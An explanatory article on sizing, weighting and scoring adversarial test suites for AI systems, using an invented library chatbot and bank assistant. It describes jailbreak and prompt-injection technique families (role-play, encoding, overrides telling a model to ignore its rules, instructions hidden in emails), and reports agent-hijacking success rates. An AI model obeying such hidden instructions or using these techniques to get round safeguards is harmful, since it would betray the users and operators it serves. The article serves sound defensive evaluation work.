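# Sizing and weighting adversarial test suites for AI systems when the attack distribution is unknown

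## What an adversarial test suite is, and why attacks cannot simply be sampled

An adversarial test suite is a set of hostile inputs that testers run against an AI system to see whether its safeguards hold, together with the rules for running those inputs and scoring the responses. This testing is also called red teaming or, when the aim is to talk a chatbot out of its restrictions, jailbreaking. Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before deploying a new model, and that regulators have begun to treat these evaluations as their main evidence.

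An adversarial test suite contains only a tiny fraction of the attacks that people could try. Its designers have to choose how many tests to run, which kinds to include, and how much each kind should count in the final score. Testers of ordinary software make many of these choices by finding out how customers use the product and testing a representative sample of that use. Nobody can draw a representative sample of future attacks, so designers of adversarial suites need another way to justify their choices.

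### The parts of a suite

Imagine a public library with a chatbot that answers questions about books and opening hours. The library also runs a weekly quiz. The chatbot's instructions contain the quiz answer and an order to keep it secret until Friday. The librarian wants to know whether visitors can get the answer out of the chatbot early.

The goal of an attack is the harmful result the attacker wants, stated without disguise. Here, the attacker wants the chatbot to reveal this week's answer. A technique is how the attacker disguises or delivers the goal to get past the safeguards. A visitor might ask the chatbot to play a character who knows the answer (role-play), or to give the answer in some kind of code (encoding). A test case combines one goal, one technique and a fixed setting of the system (the same model with the same instructions). Each run of a test case is an attempt. The distinction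 is needed because a chatbot's output varies from run to run, and a case that fails three times may succeed on the fourth.

A judge, who may be a person or another AI model, must then decide whether a response counts as a success for the attacker. Suppose the chatbot withholds the answer but mentions that it is a river in Africa. The librarian needs a rule for such replies before the testing starts, and the rule has to be sensible as well as exact. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the example of a rule that counts a response as undesirable whenever it contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that rule without error, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

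Goals need the same scrutiny. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the prompts that an earlier jailbreaking study had used as examples of forbidden requests. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they found that complying with one would clearly break the provider's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. In a suite built on goals like these, many attacks can be counted as successful even though the system did nothing harmful.

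If the library also wants to protect borrowers' addresses, it has two classes of harm to test. It can cross these with the families of techniques to make a table, where each cell is a combination such as "quiz answer by role-play" or "borrower's address by encoding". The designer can use the cells to state which kinds of attack the suite has tried and which it has not.

These terms also prevent a common misreading of "attack success rate". Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the published figure is usually the share of goals that attackers achieved, not the share of attacks that succeeded. For example, if an attacker tries each of twenty techniques once on each of ten goals, and exactly one technique works for each goal, the attacker achieves 100% of the goals but only 5% of the attempts succeed.

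### How reliability testers choose their inputs

Software engineers long ago found a good way to test programs that have too many possible inputs to try them all, at least for ordinary use. They use an operational profile, which Musa and Ackerman (1989) define in *Quantifying Software Validation* as a specification of a program's inputs and their relative frequencies. Testers select cases in proportion to those frequencies, record the running time between failures, and continue until the failure rate is low enough at the confidence they want.

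John Musa, who developed the method at Bell Labs, worked through a telephone example in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*. The product forwards calls to whatever number the subscriber has entered. Processing fax calls made up 17% of the profile, so the testers gave it 85 of their 500 test cases. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, also points out that if a deadline cuts testing short, the operations customers use most will have had the most testing.

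The method is powerful because test results can predict how often a system will fail in use. Musa and Ackerman write that if testers pick cases strictly at random according to the profile, the failure rate at the end of testing should match the rate customers later see. In their worked example, the testers observed 98 failures in about 11 hours of processor time and could say with 95% certainty that the system would fail no more than about 1.5 times per processor hour.

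The link depends on the profile not changing. Musa and Ackerman describe three statistical models of failure, two of them for software that engineers are still repairing, and the profile is fixed in all three. This assumption is reasonable for a telephone service, because customers do not start sending more faxes when the fax code has a bug.

### Why attacks do not come with a profile

Attackers go where a system is weak, and when they find a weakness they use it again and tell others. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) tried to apply reliability methods to security and examined where the analogy is weak. One weakness is that reliability theory assumes that inputs arrive more or less at random, whereas people may create a threatening environment deliberately. Another is that some vulnerabilities, once found, allow many further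 breaches with little effort, so breaches come in clusters.

This makes attacks hard to sample. In the telephone example, an input that one caller in a million produces will cause trouble for about one caller in a million. In the library, a trick that one visitor in a million would think of can be in general use within days if it works and the visitor posts it online. How often attackers use a technique depends on how well it works, which is what the suite is meant to measure, so the designer would need the test results before drawing the sample.

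Attackers also react to defences. Littlewood and colleagues describe how an attacker learns about a system, invents attacks that neither she nor the owner had imagined at the start, and drops approaches that have failed. They conclude that security will never have the "fixed operational profile" of reliability work. Even failed attempts can be valuable to an attacker. Someone who has tried half of all possible passwords could sell the list to another attacker.

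The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, has measured how much this adaptation can matter. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, covers attacks that plant instructions in the emails, files and websites an AI agent reads during a task, in the hope that the agent will follow them. CAISI tested agents running on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, and the strongest known attack succeeded only 11% of the time. CAISI and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model, using some of the simulated office tasks and keeping others for the final test. In that test, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, including a bank, that they weren't designed for.

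The model is now old, and the 81% should not be read as a figure for current systems. The gap between the two numbers still matters. The 11% was a sound measurement of attacks devised before the model existed, but it would have been far too low as a forecast of what a determined attacker would achieve.

An attack log covers only past attempts that somebody detected, and Littlewood and colleagues note that a system's owner may miss some breaches entirely. Outsiders have even less data. Kaur compared two well-known public collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the test prompts differ from real attacks. Measuring that would require a large public collection of real attack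 traffic, and Kaur knows of none.

A new system has no logs. For new products, Musa suggested taking the frequencies from an earlier release, a similar system or the business case, but none of these helps much with attacks. A business case estimates how many customers will use each function, not how many people will abuse it. Attackers of an earlier release faced different safeguards and often had less to gain. For example, people have little reason to try to talk a chatbot into paying out money before it is able to make payments.

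CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and succeeded at least once against every model. The results are strong evidence of what a motivated crowd can find, but much weaker evidence of how often different attacks occur outside the contest, because the entrants were attacking contest scenarios and their motives may have differed from a fraudster's.

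A test run with no failures supports a narrower conclusion in adversarial testing than in reliability testing, because all of a system's failures might occur on inputs that the suite rarely includes and attackers use constantly. Kaur therefore argues that we can infer nothing about deployment from such a result without an assumption linking the test inputs to the real ones. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) recommends reading red-teaming results as evidence about the search the testers carried out, not as a list of everything an adversary could achieve.

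### Unknown frequencies and moving ones

The attack distribution describes how often real attackers would pursue each goal and use each technique against the deployed system. It may be unknown but stable, or it may change in response to the defence. These two problems call for different treatment.

Suppose the librarian does not know how many of the quiz cheats use role-play and how many use encoding. If the cheats choose a method out of habit and stick to it, she can keep records for a few months until the shares settle, then weight her test results to match. But if she blocks role-play and the cheats switch to encoding, her old records no longer reflect the attacks the chatbot faces. Collecting more records will not help, because the frequencies change whenever she acts on what she has learned.

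Most real systems probably face some of each. Many attackers copy a trick from the internet, try it and leave, and past frequencies may be a fair guide to what they will do. Goals also seem likely to change more slowly than techniques (people wanted to steal from banks long before chatbots existed). But a designer who treats the whole distribution as stable will put the fewest tests on attacks that last year's attackers had no reason to try, even though this year's attackers may have a reason to try them.

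Littlewood and colleagues were unsure whether the difference between attackers and nature is decisive. They noted that an attacker's invention and an unforeseen accident look much alike to a system's owner, who anticipated neither. They saw no need to give up probability, as long as it means a degree of belief rather than a long-run frequency. That seems right, and it lets a designer write down a belief about attackers and draw tests from it. The result then holds for the attackers she assumed, and applies to real ones only as far as her belief is correct.

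### A bank's assistant, and the decisions its designer faces

One example will serve for all the calculations that follow. It is invented, and so are its numbers. A bank is about to launch an assistant that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. The bank worries about four classes of harm:

- abusive content in the assistant's replies
- wrongful refunds
- disclosure of customer data
- help with large-scale fraud

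It sorts the techniques into six families: role-play, encoding, switching to another language, gradual escalation over several messages, false claims of authority, and instructions hidden in material the assistant reads. Four classes crossed with six families give 24 cells. The budget allows 2,400 test cases.

The bank could draw up an operational profile of ordinary mail by counting its years of emails about lost cards and disputed charges. For attacks, it has its fraud department's files, which come from telephone calls and web forms. Those files contain no case of instructions hidden in an email to hijack an assistant, because the bank has not had an assistant until now. Allocating the 2,400 test cases in proportion to the files would therefore leave none for such attacks. An equal split would cover every cell with 100 cases, but it would give a rude reply as many cases as a mass fraud.

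So the designer has to make the choices openly and defend them. *The Illusion of Evaluation* asks the person who will act on the results to state the proposed action, the claim that would justify it, the adversary, the test budget, the acceptable uncertainty, and the attack routes the test does not cover. A textbook chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, asks for a written test specification that lists the attack categories, the minimum number of tests for each, their intended difficulty, and the scoring rules. To meet these demands, the bank has to make a series of decisions in order, because the early ones constrain the later ones.

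1. What must the result show? Opening the assistant to every customer needs a different claim from replacing one version with another.
2. How should the bank divide up the possible attacks, and when has the suite covered a cell? The 24 cells are one division among many.
3. How many test goals does the claim require? A budget of 2,400 cases may be ample for a common failure and hopeless for a rare one.
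4. How many attempts should each case get, given that a fraudster can write to the bank as often as he likes?
5. How much worse is one harm than another, and who at the bank is entitled to say so?
6. Which tests should go into each cell, and which people or programs should produce them?
7. What use can the bank make of past incidents, its own and other people's?
8. When may the testers stop, and how soon will attackers or changes to the assistant make the suite out of date?

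## Deciding what the result must show

The bank's designer has to know what the bank wants to show before she can decide how many tests to run. It might want to show that attackers can trick the assistant into paying a wrongful refund, that a new version is safer than the old one, or that attacks succeed less often than some stated limit. Each claim needs different evidence, and a suite built for one can be nearly useless for another.

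### Showing that a failure exists

One successful attack is enough to show that a failure exists, no matter how the testers chose their attacks or how many others didn't work. The testers only need to repeat the attack successfully and have someone check that the assistant really did something harmful.

A lot of red teaming aims only to find examples of bad behaviour, including kinds that nobody had thought of. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise the way researchers compare attack success rates, but they exempt this kind of testing, which doesn't need to measure anything. If an expert finds three ways to get a wrongful refund, the bank has to fix all three, and it gains little from knowing what percentage of her attempts they represent.

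A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. If the expert spends a week on the assistant and never gets a refund, the assistant may be robust, or the expert may have had the wrong ideas. Kaur suggests asking how often the same search would succeed against a weak system and against an acceptable one. If a week of expert work breaks 90% of weak assistants and 10% of acceptable ones, an unsuccessful week is nine times as likely with an acceptable assistant as with a weak one. If the figures are 90% and 85%, an unsuccessful week is only one and a half times as likely, so the bank has learned very little.

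These percentages are illustrative. To estimate the first, the bank would have to have its experts test an assistant with a known weakness. Kaur also warns against counting every message as a separate test, because an expert who sends a hundred messages and learns from each reply has carried out only one test.

### Showing that one version is safer

A comparison needs the same tests and scoring for both versions. The tests don't have to mirror real attacks, so a comparison is often easier to defend than a failure rate. OpenAI tested its GPT-Live and AVM voice models on the same synthetic attacks. On illicit behaviour, GPT-Live-1 had a safety score of 0.97 and AVM had 0.63. OpenAI claims the GPT-Live models did as well as AVM or better throughout the tests, but it warns that the scores don't show how safe the models are across all real traffic.

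But "the same tests" can mean the same prompts and scoring, or only the same scoring. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is guidance from nine countries and the European Union on automated tests of what models can do. It doesn't cover red teaming, but its advice on comparisons also applies here. Scoring rules and graders should always match. Whether the prompts should match depends on the purpose, because a prompt that suits one model may not elicit another's best performance.

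Adversarial testers can compare two versions of a system by running the same attacks on both or by spending equal effort attacking each. Suppose the bank's engineers have repaired the assistant against last year's attacks. Rerunning those attacks on both versions will show whether the repairs worked. To learn which version is harder to break, the bank should give equally skilled testers the same number of days on each and let them invent new attacks. In CAISI's tests, newly developed attacks raised the attack success rate from 11% to 81%, which suggests that the two results could differ widely. Identical attacks are also unfair if the developers trained one version on them.

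Small differences in procedure can spoil a comparison. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) used an AI attacker to pursue five goals against each of three models, with one conversation of up to ten rounds per goal. The attacker succeeded on two goals against Claude Opus 4.6 and on one each against Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. But the attacker had safety training, and it refused to write an attack on three turns, all against Gemini. Gemini therefore faced fewer attacks, and Owiredu-Ashley concludes that its rate can't be compared directly with the others. Apart from the lost turns, the models differed by only one conversation.

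Comparing two versions can also take far more tests than people expect. By Kaur's calculation, testers need about 3,700 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Ruling out a 1% failure rate for a single version takes only 299 prompts, if none of them causes a failure.

### Showing that failures are rarer than a limit

To claim that failures are rarer than some limit, the bank needs to define a population of tests and sample from it at random. If it lists 3,000 ways of asking for a wrongful refund and draws 300 at random, the results support a claim about all 3,000. If the testers pick their favourites instead, the results describe only the tests they picked, however many they run.

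NIST's *New Report* makes the same distinction for ordinary benchmarks, separating a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population are less certain because they have to allow for which questions happened to be in the set. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the fixed set but not across the wider population.

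It is fairly easy to imagine the wider population of physics questions. With attacks, the designer has to say what the population is.

### The threat model behind a rate

Chouldechova and colleagues offer a way to say it. They borrow the threat model from computer security, where it describes the attacker a defence must withstand, and add probabilities. Their probabilistic threat model has these parts:

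- The success criteria state exactly which responses count as harmful. For the bank, a refund is wrongful if the bank's written rules forbid it.
- The goal distribution lists the goals an attacker may pursue and gives the probability of each.
- The conditions cover everything else that affects the attack, such as the attacker's access, techniques and number of attempts.

Once the designer adds a rule for counting successes, these parts define what statisticians call an estimand, which here is the probability that an attacker achieves a goal drawn from the distribution. The attack success rate from a test estimates the true value of this probability. The test uses a judge in place of the success criteria and a finite list of goals in place of the distribution, and either may be a poor substitute.

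Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing rates, and a larger sample can't fix a failure to meet either one. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the true quantities are worth comparing. In their medical analogy, nobody would judge a new drug by comparing its patients' two-year survival with three-year survival on the old drug. The second, measurement validity, is that the rates measure what they are supposed to measure.

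A buyer can't look up a single success rate for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, because the rate depends heavily on the test conditions. VentureBeat reports that an attack hidden in material the model was reading failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model was operating a graphical interface, with extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

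The goal distribution is the hardest part for the bank to justify, because the designer has to assume one and every rate she reports depends on it. Suppose version A of the assistant fails on 2% of fraud goals and 10% of abuse goals, while version B fails on 4% of each. If half the goals are fraud, A fails 6% of the time and B looks safer. If 80% are fraud, the same responses give A a failure rate of 3.6%, and A looks safer. The choice of distribution can reverse the ranking unless one version does at least as well as the other on every class of goal.

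Comparing one class of harm with another is riskier still. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a suite may contain the equivalent of a beginner's test on one subject and a graduate-level test on another. If the bank's assistant fails on 1% of refund goals and 4% of abuse goals, it may be better at protecting money, or the refund attacks may have been weaker. The comparison would make sense if the goals came from real users' requests in their natural proportions.

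Developers already publish rates from stipulated sets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for challenging and representative prompts. OpenAI built the challenging set around cases that its existing models had not handled ideally, and says that the error rates are not representative of average traffic. The source of the attacks also matters. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and on 3.77% of attacks in OpenAI's tests of instructions hidden in other material. Both figures are useful as long as anyone quoting them says which attacks produced them, but neither is the probability of a real breach.

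### One try against many

The number of attempts is among the easiest conditions to overlook. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined Huang and colleagues' comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from 2023. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method, which samples the model's responses under many output settings, and 0.31 for a rival method, which searches automatically for a string of characters to add to the request.

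The winning method took eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 responses per goal, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. The rival method refined its string over 500 steps but got only one response per goal. The winning method's success rate was therefore close to the chance of at least one success in 392 tries, while the rival's was the chance of success in one try.

A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Let *p* be the probability that one attempt at a particular goal succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent and *p* stays the same, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

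1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 1%, an attacker has about a 10% chance of success within ten attempts, 39% within 50 and 98% within 392. Almost any attack can look strong if testers repeat it often enough. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would also have given the rival method 392 tries, using strings from different steps of its search.

They also reran the experiment, taking 49 responses to each request at each setting. Success in one try stayed near 0.2 at most settings, but success within 49 tries rose as the settings made the output more random. This happens because the formula applies to each goal separately. If an attacker always achieves two of ten goals and never achieves the other eight, the success rate is 20% after either one try or 49. If the attacker instead has a 20% chance of achieving each goal on each try, the one-try rate is still 20%, but 49 tries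 will almost certainly be enough to achieve all ten.

For the same reason, putting an average rate into the formula can give a badly wrong answer. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Putting 4.7% into the formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

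When a source reports results for several attempt counts, readers have to compare systems at the same count. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for two Claude models on one benchmark. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. For the older Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. Opus 5 did better at both attempt counts, but comparing its 15-attempt figure with the one-attempt figure for Opus 4.8 would make it look four times as vulnerable.

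Repeating an undisguised request is also a demanding baseline for new attacks. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods and counted a goal as achieved if any of about 50 tries worked, but they gave the undisguised requests only one try each. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests undisguised to Llama 2 7B Chat and sampled 50 responses to each, with output randomness set high. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and many had scored below 60%.

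The 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable because the judges differed. The model is also old, and an ordinary bank customer could not change the assistant's output settings. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that a clever disguise explains a high score until someone has tried asking plainly the same number of times.

### "Harmful" requests that broke no policy

Another reason for caution about the 83% is that many of the 160 requests were not clearly harmful. In the original study, 31% to 52% of the requests succeeded on the first try with no disguise, depending on the model, and the share reached 80% to 94% in some categories. The adult-content requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps and one for an explanation of how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that answering these would not violate the providers' policies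 under any reasonable reading.

The ten political requests mentioned earlier tended to ask whether the model *could* do something forbidden instead of asking it to do it. In two cases, the example response from Llama 3 just asked the user for more information. Llama 3 refused the one request that would clearly have broken the policy. Yet the original study presented the high success rate in this category as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban on political activities.

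The bank could easily make the same mistake. An honest customer might ask "Can you refund a payment without a receipt?", and "yes, in some cases" may be the correct answer. The test should ask for a particular refund that the rules forbid, and count the attack as successful only if the assistant issues it. The judge will still make errors, possibly more on one version than another, and the bank will have to correct for them.

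### Writing the bank's claim

If the bank's managers announced that they had tested the assistant extensively and found it highly resistant to fraud, nobody could say what result would prove them wrong. Published reports often leave out even the basic counts. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on advanced models, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of harmful outcomes and tests.

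The bank is about to open the assistant to every customer, so for refunds it needs a claim about a limit. Before testing starts, the designer could write:

> At 95% confidence, version 1 of the assistant, with its launch settings, fails on fewer than 1% of the 18,000 wrongful-refund cases on the bank's list. The list pairs each of 3,000 goals with one prepared version of each of six techniques, and every case has the same chance of selection. The assistant fails a case if, in at least one of ten attempts from an ordinary customer account, it issues a refund that the bank's written rules forbid. The claim does not cover other techniques, attackers who change their approach after seeing a reply, or the share of real attacks that would succeed.

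This is much less comforting than "highly resistant to fraud", but people can check it and argue with it. The head of the fraud department might object that criminals will mostly use instructions hidden in emails, which make up only a sixth of the list. The designer could then give those cases a higher chance of selection, or make a separate claim about them. Someone else might ask why the bank stops at ten attempts when a fraudster would keep trying.

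The other harms don't need the same kind of claim. For help with large-scale fraud, the bank may decide that one confirmed success is enough to delay the launch, and send its experts to look for one. When version 2 arrives, the bank can run both versions on the same cases and give its testers equal time to attack each.

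## Dividing the attack space and measuring coverage

The bank's claim about refunds depends on a list of goals and six techniques. A reader might ask why there are six, and whether a fraudster could use a seventh. To answer, the designer needs a map of the possible attacks, a rule for placing each attack on it, and a measure of how much of it the suite covers.

### Crossing harms with techniques

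The map should list harms and techniques separately. If the bank used a single list that included both "disclosure of customer data" and "encoding", an encoded request for a customer's address would belong under both headings. Two testers might file it differently, and the test counts for each heading would mean very little.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) treats harms and techniques as independent dimensions, because attackers can use one technique for many harms and many techniques for the same harm. The benchmark applies 12 attacks to undisguised requests from 11 classes of harm. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also crosses its jailbreak methods with 16 categories of harm.

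The designer has to judge how finely to divide each dimension. If she split every harm and every technique in two and divided the same budget equally, she would have 96 cells with 25 cases each instead of 24 with 100, and she would know less about each cell. A reasonable rule is to split a class only when the bank would act differently on the two results, for instance because different teams would make the repairs.

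### Language, channel, turns and tools

Attacks also differ in ways that a table of harms and techniques doesn't show. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers evaluate the safety of language models, argues that the usual datasets are repetitive, only in English, and limited to a single turn (one message and one reply).

The number of turns in an attack can substantially change test results. Conley and Chang (2026), of Cisco's AI security research team, tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single-turn prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The two kinds of test ranked the models differently and found failures in different places. Cisco sells security products, so independent replication would be useful, but a bank whose customers hold multi-turn conversations has good reason to consider that turn count may matter.

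The designer therefore adds three dimensions to her map:

| Dimension | Settings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | abusive content, wrongful refund, disclosure of data, help with fraud | 4 |
| Technique | role-play, encoding, switching language, gradual escalation, false authority, hidden instructions | 6 |
| Customer's main language | English, Spanish, Polish | 3 |
| Channel | text of an email, attached file | 2 |
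| Turns | one email, an exchange of several | 2 |

Multiplying the numbers gives 4 × 6 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 288 combinations.

Tool access could be a sixth dimension. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks that succeed when a model produces harmful text from attacks that need the model to act, such as by using a tool. The bank's assistant will have its refund tool switched on for every customer, so the designer keeps that setting fixed. If the bank also planned a version that could only draft replies, she would have 576 combinations.

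Some of the 288 combinations can't occur. Gradual escalation needs several messages, so it can't happen in a single email, which rules out 24 combinations (4 harms × 3 languages × 2 channels). The designer should remove these before testing starts. Otherwise the suite can never reach full coverage, or a tester will assign cases to them that don't belong there.

### How MLCommons built its taxonomy

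The bank's six families are a rough classification of techniques. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, February 2026), usually called Jailbreak 0.7, provides a much more careful classification of attacks, with rules for using it to build a benchmark. MLCommons, the consortium behind it, stresses that it is not a benchmark release.

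The taxonomy covers attacks that consist of a single prompt from an ordinary user. Every division answers the same question: how has the attacker manipulated the prompt? At the top are four families:

- Perturbation changes the spelling or wording of a request but keeps its meaning.
- Encoding abuse puts the request into another representation or format.
- Overt carriers challenge the restrictions openly, for example through role-play or an instruction to ignore the rules.
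- Composition and ordering depends on how the parts of the prompt are arranged, such as an innocent opening before the harmful request.

These divide into eight categories and then into seventeen leaves, the most specific classes. Each attack belongs to exactly one leaf, chosen by its dominant mechanism. Without this rule, a tester could file one attack under three leaves and appear to have covered all three. The developers also had to use a single criterion for each split and write it down, so that different people would place a new attack in the same leaf.

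The rule reduces coverage because real attacks often combine techniques. Jailbreak 0.7 leaves out attacks in which no single mechanism dominates, and there may be many of them. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports that in one curated collection of prompt injections (instructions planted in material that a model reads), the median template combined three techniques.

To build the tree, Maple and colleagues searched four research databases and several public lists for attacks that appeared between 2015 and 2025. They drafted the top levels from existing knowledge and then tried to place every attack they had collected. When an attack fitted two leaves or none, they first tightened the definitions, and split or merged branches only if that failed.

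They also set rules for when to stop revising the tree. A complete pass through the collection had to end without a new branch, split or merge. No two classes could describe the same mechanism, every leaf needed at least one real example, and every attack had to fit exactly one leaf. The tree also had to remain small and clear enough for practitioners to use. Meeting these rules is good evidence that the tree fits the attacks in the collection, but not that it covers unpublished attacks, since those could not have prompted a revision.

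The taxonomy also gives prevalence values, which Maple and colleagues explain in version 1.0 as each mechanism's share of the evidence base. A value of 30% for role-play would mean that 30% of the collected evidence concerned role-play, not that 30% of attackers use it. The collectors gave priority to attacks with a clear threat model, reproducible materials and measured results, which few fraudsters publish.

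How often a method appears in publications can differ greatly from how often attackers use it. Of the 932 papers that Iyer and colleagues analysed, 376 mention one automated method for finding disruptive strings of characters, under 29 different names. Researchers probably mention it so often because it is a standard point of comparison. If the bank gave that method 40% of its tests to match its share of the papers, it would learn almost nothing about its own customers.

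The taxonomy sorts mechanisms into three tiers. The benchmark reports its results on Tier 1, while Tiers 2 and 3 are for wider research and future expansion. The bank could do the same by limiting its formal claim to a fixed set of techniques and running newer ones alongside.

It can't simply copy the tree, however, because Jailbreak 0.7 excludes three of the bank's six families: attacks spread over several turns, attacks that work across languages, and instructions hidden in outside material. Hidden instructions may be the most dangerous family for an assistant that reads email.

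### The share of cells tested

The simplest measure of coverage is the number of cells with at least one valid test, divided by the number of cells on the map. It works well for finding large gaps. Iyer and colleagues drew a map with four targets and six kinds of technique, then placed the well-known public benchmarks HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo on it. Together they covered at most 6 of the 24 cells. None of the three tested attacks that aim to disrupt a service, and adding three more benchmarks covered no new cells.

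The percentage depends heavily on how the cells are drawn and counted. When Iyer and colleagues weighted each cell by the number of specific attack types in it, the same benchmarks covered about 80% of the map, because most of the published attack types fall in the few cells that the benchmarks test.

Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure, arguing that the higher one treats research attention as a measure of a threat's importance. They have a point, but counting every cell equally is also a choice. Five of their 24 cells contain no attack types. One of these covers the theft of information through instructions in outside material, even though two of the benchmarks test for it. The classification presumably puts such attacks under a different target. Placing attacks takes judgement, and when two people independently sorted 115 of them, they chose the same cell 86% of the time.

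Coverage also depends on the level of the map at which it is measured. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* includes at least one attack from each of the eight categories, which is 100% coverage at that level. But it has only twelve attacks, and each belongs to one leaf, so it can cover at most 12 of the 17 leaves, or 71%. Maple and colleagues left one attack out of the results because of a limitation in their automated judge, which lowers the maximum to 65%. They state that they don't claim full coverage of the leaves.

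The most serious weakness is that one test is enough to count a cell as covered. If the bank's assistant fails 5% of the possible tests in a cell, a single random test has a 95% chance of missing the problem, while a hundred random tests have less than a 1% chance of missing it. The coverage percentage is the same in both cases, so the designer should always report the number of tests in each cell beside it.

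### Covering every pair and every triple

When a program has too many combinations of settings to try them all, software testers usually use combinatorial testing. It relies on the idea that many faults appear when two or three particular settings occur together, whatever the other settings are. A suite has full *t*-way coverage if every possible combination of settings from any *t* dimensions appears in at least one test. For example, full 2-way coverage requires every pair of settings from different dimensions to appear.

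The bank's map has 110 pairs across its five dimensions, such as "role-play with Polish" and "refund with attached file". One test case covers ten pairs, because it has five settings and there are ten ways to choose two of them.

The minimum number of cases comes from the two largest dimensions. Six techniques and four harms make 24 pairs, and a case can contain only one technique and one harm, so the suite needs at least 24 cases. Here is one way to do it with exactly 24:

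1. Number the techniques 0 to 5 and the harms 0 to 3, and write one case for each of the 24 pairs.
2. Add the technique's number to the harm's number. The remainder after dividing the sum by three decides which of the three languages to use.
3. If the same sum is even, use the text of an email. If it is odd, use an attached file.
4. Halve the harm's number, round down, and add the technique's number. If the result is even, use one email. If it is odd, use an exchange of several.

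Gradual escalation must always use several emails, so the designer overrides the last step for that technique. All the other pairs still appear.

Covering every triple of values takes at least 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 cases, the product of the sizes of the three largest dimensions, and an arrangement similar to the one for pairs achieves that minimum. Thus 24 cases can cover every pair and 72 can cover every triple, compared with 288 for every full combination.

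A small test suite can miss failures that need a specific combination of settings. For example, the assistant might pay a wrongful refund only when an attacker uses role-play, in Polish, over several emails. That failure depends on the harm (the refund), technique, language and number of turns. These four factors have 144 combinations, and a suite of 24 cases can include at most 24 of them, so it would probably miss this one.

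Chance affects test results more for AI systems than for most ordinary software. If a combination of settings crashes a program every time, one test of that combination will find the fault. An assistant may fail on one wording and not another, or on one attempt in twenty with the same wording. Full pair coverage therefore shows that the testers tried each pair, but it gives very little evidence that any pair is safe.

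With a budget of 2,400, the bank can test every combination about nine times. The 24-case suite is more useful as a quick check after each small update, or as a plan for experts whose time is scarce. It also becomes more useful as the map grows. If the designer added two levels of tool access and five types of customer account, she would have 2,880 combinations, more than her whole budget, but the minimum number of cases needed to cover every pair would rise only to 30.

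### Diversity of prompts and of successful techniques

A suite can fill every cell and still repeat itself. The 100 role-play cases about refunds might all tell the same story with the names changed. Testers can detect this with a model that converts each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. The average distance between the lists measures the suite's diversity, and a low value suggests that many of the tests are near copies.

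A high value is harder to interpret. Damianakis and Psounis point out that superficial edits can raise such scores without adding a new way to attack. Irrelevant prompts can also raise them. A suite with one refund request, one recipe and one poem would be very diverse but nearly useless to the bank.

Damianakis and Psounis count the different techniques that succeed. Their automated attacker, AutoPI, uses a prompt-injection taxonomy of six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. For each scenario, one AI model writes an injection for every sub-technique and uses feedback from another model to revise the ones that fail. Technique coverage is the fraction of classes, techniques or sub-techniques for which at least one injection succeeds.

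In AgentDojo's simulated agent tasks, AutoPI succeeded against the open model Qwen3.6-35B with all six classes and more than 90% of the techniques. None of the other attackers tested exceeded 65%. The comparison somewhat favours AutoPI because it searches the same taxonomy used for scoring, which the other attackers were not built to do.

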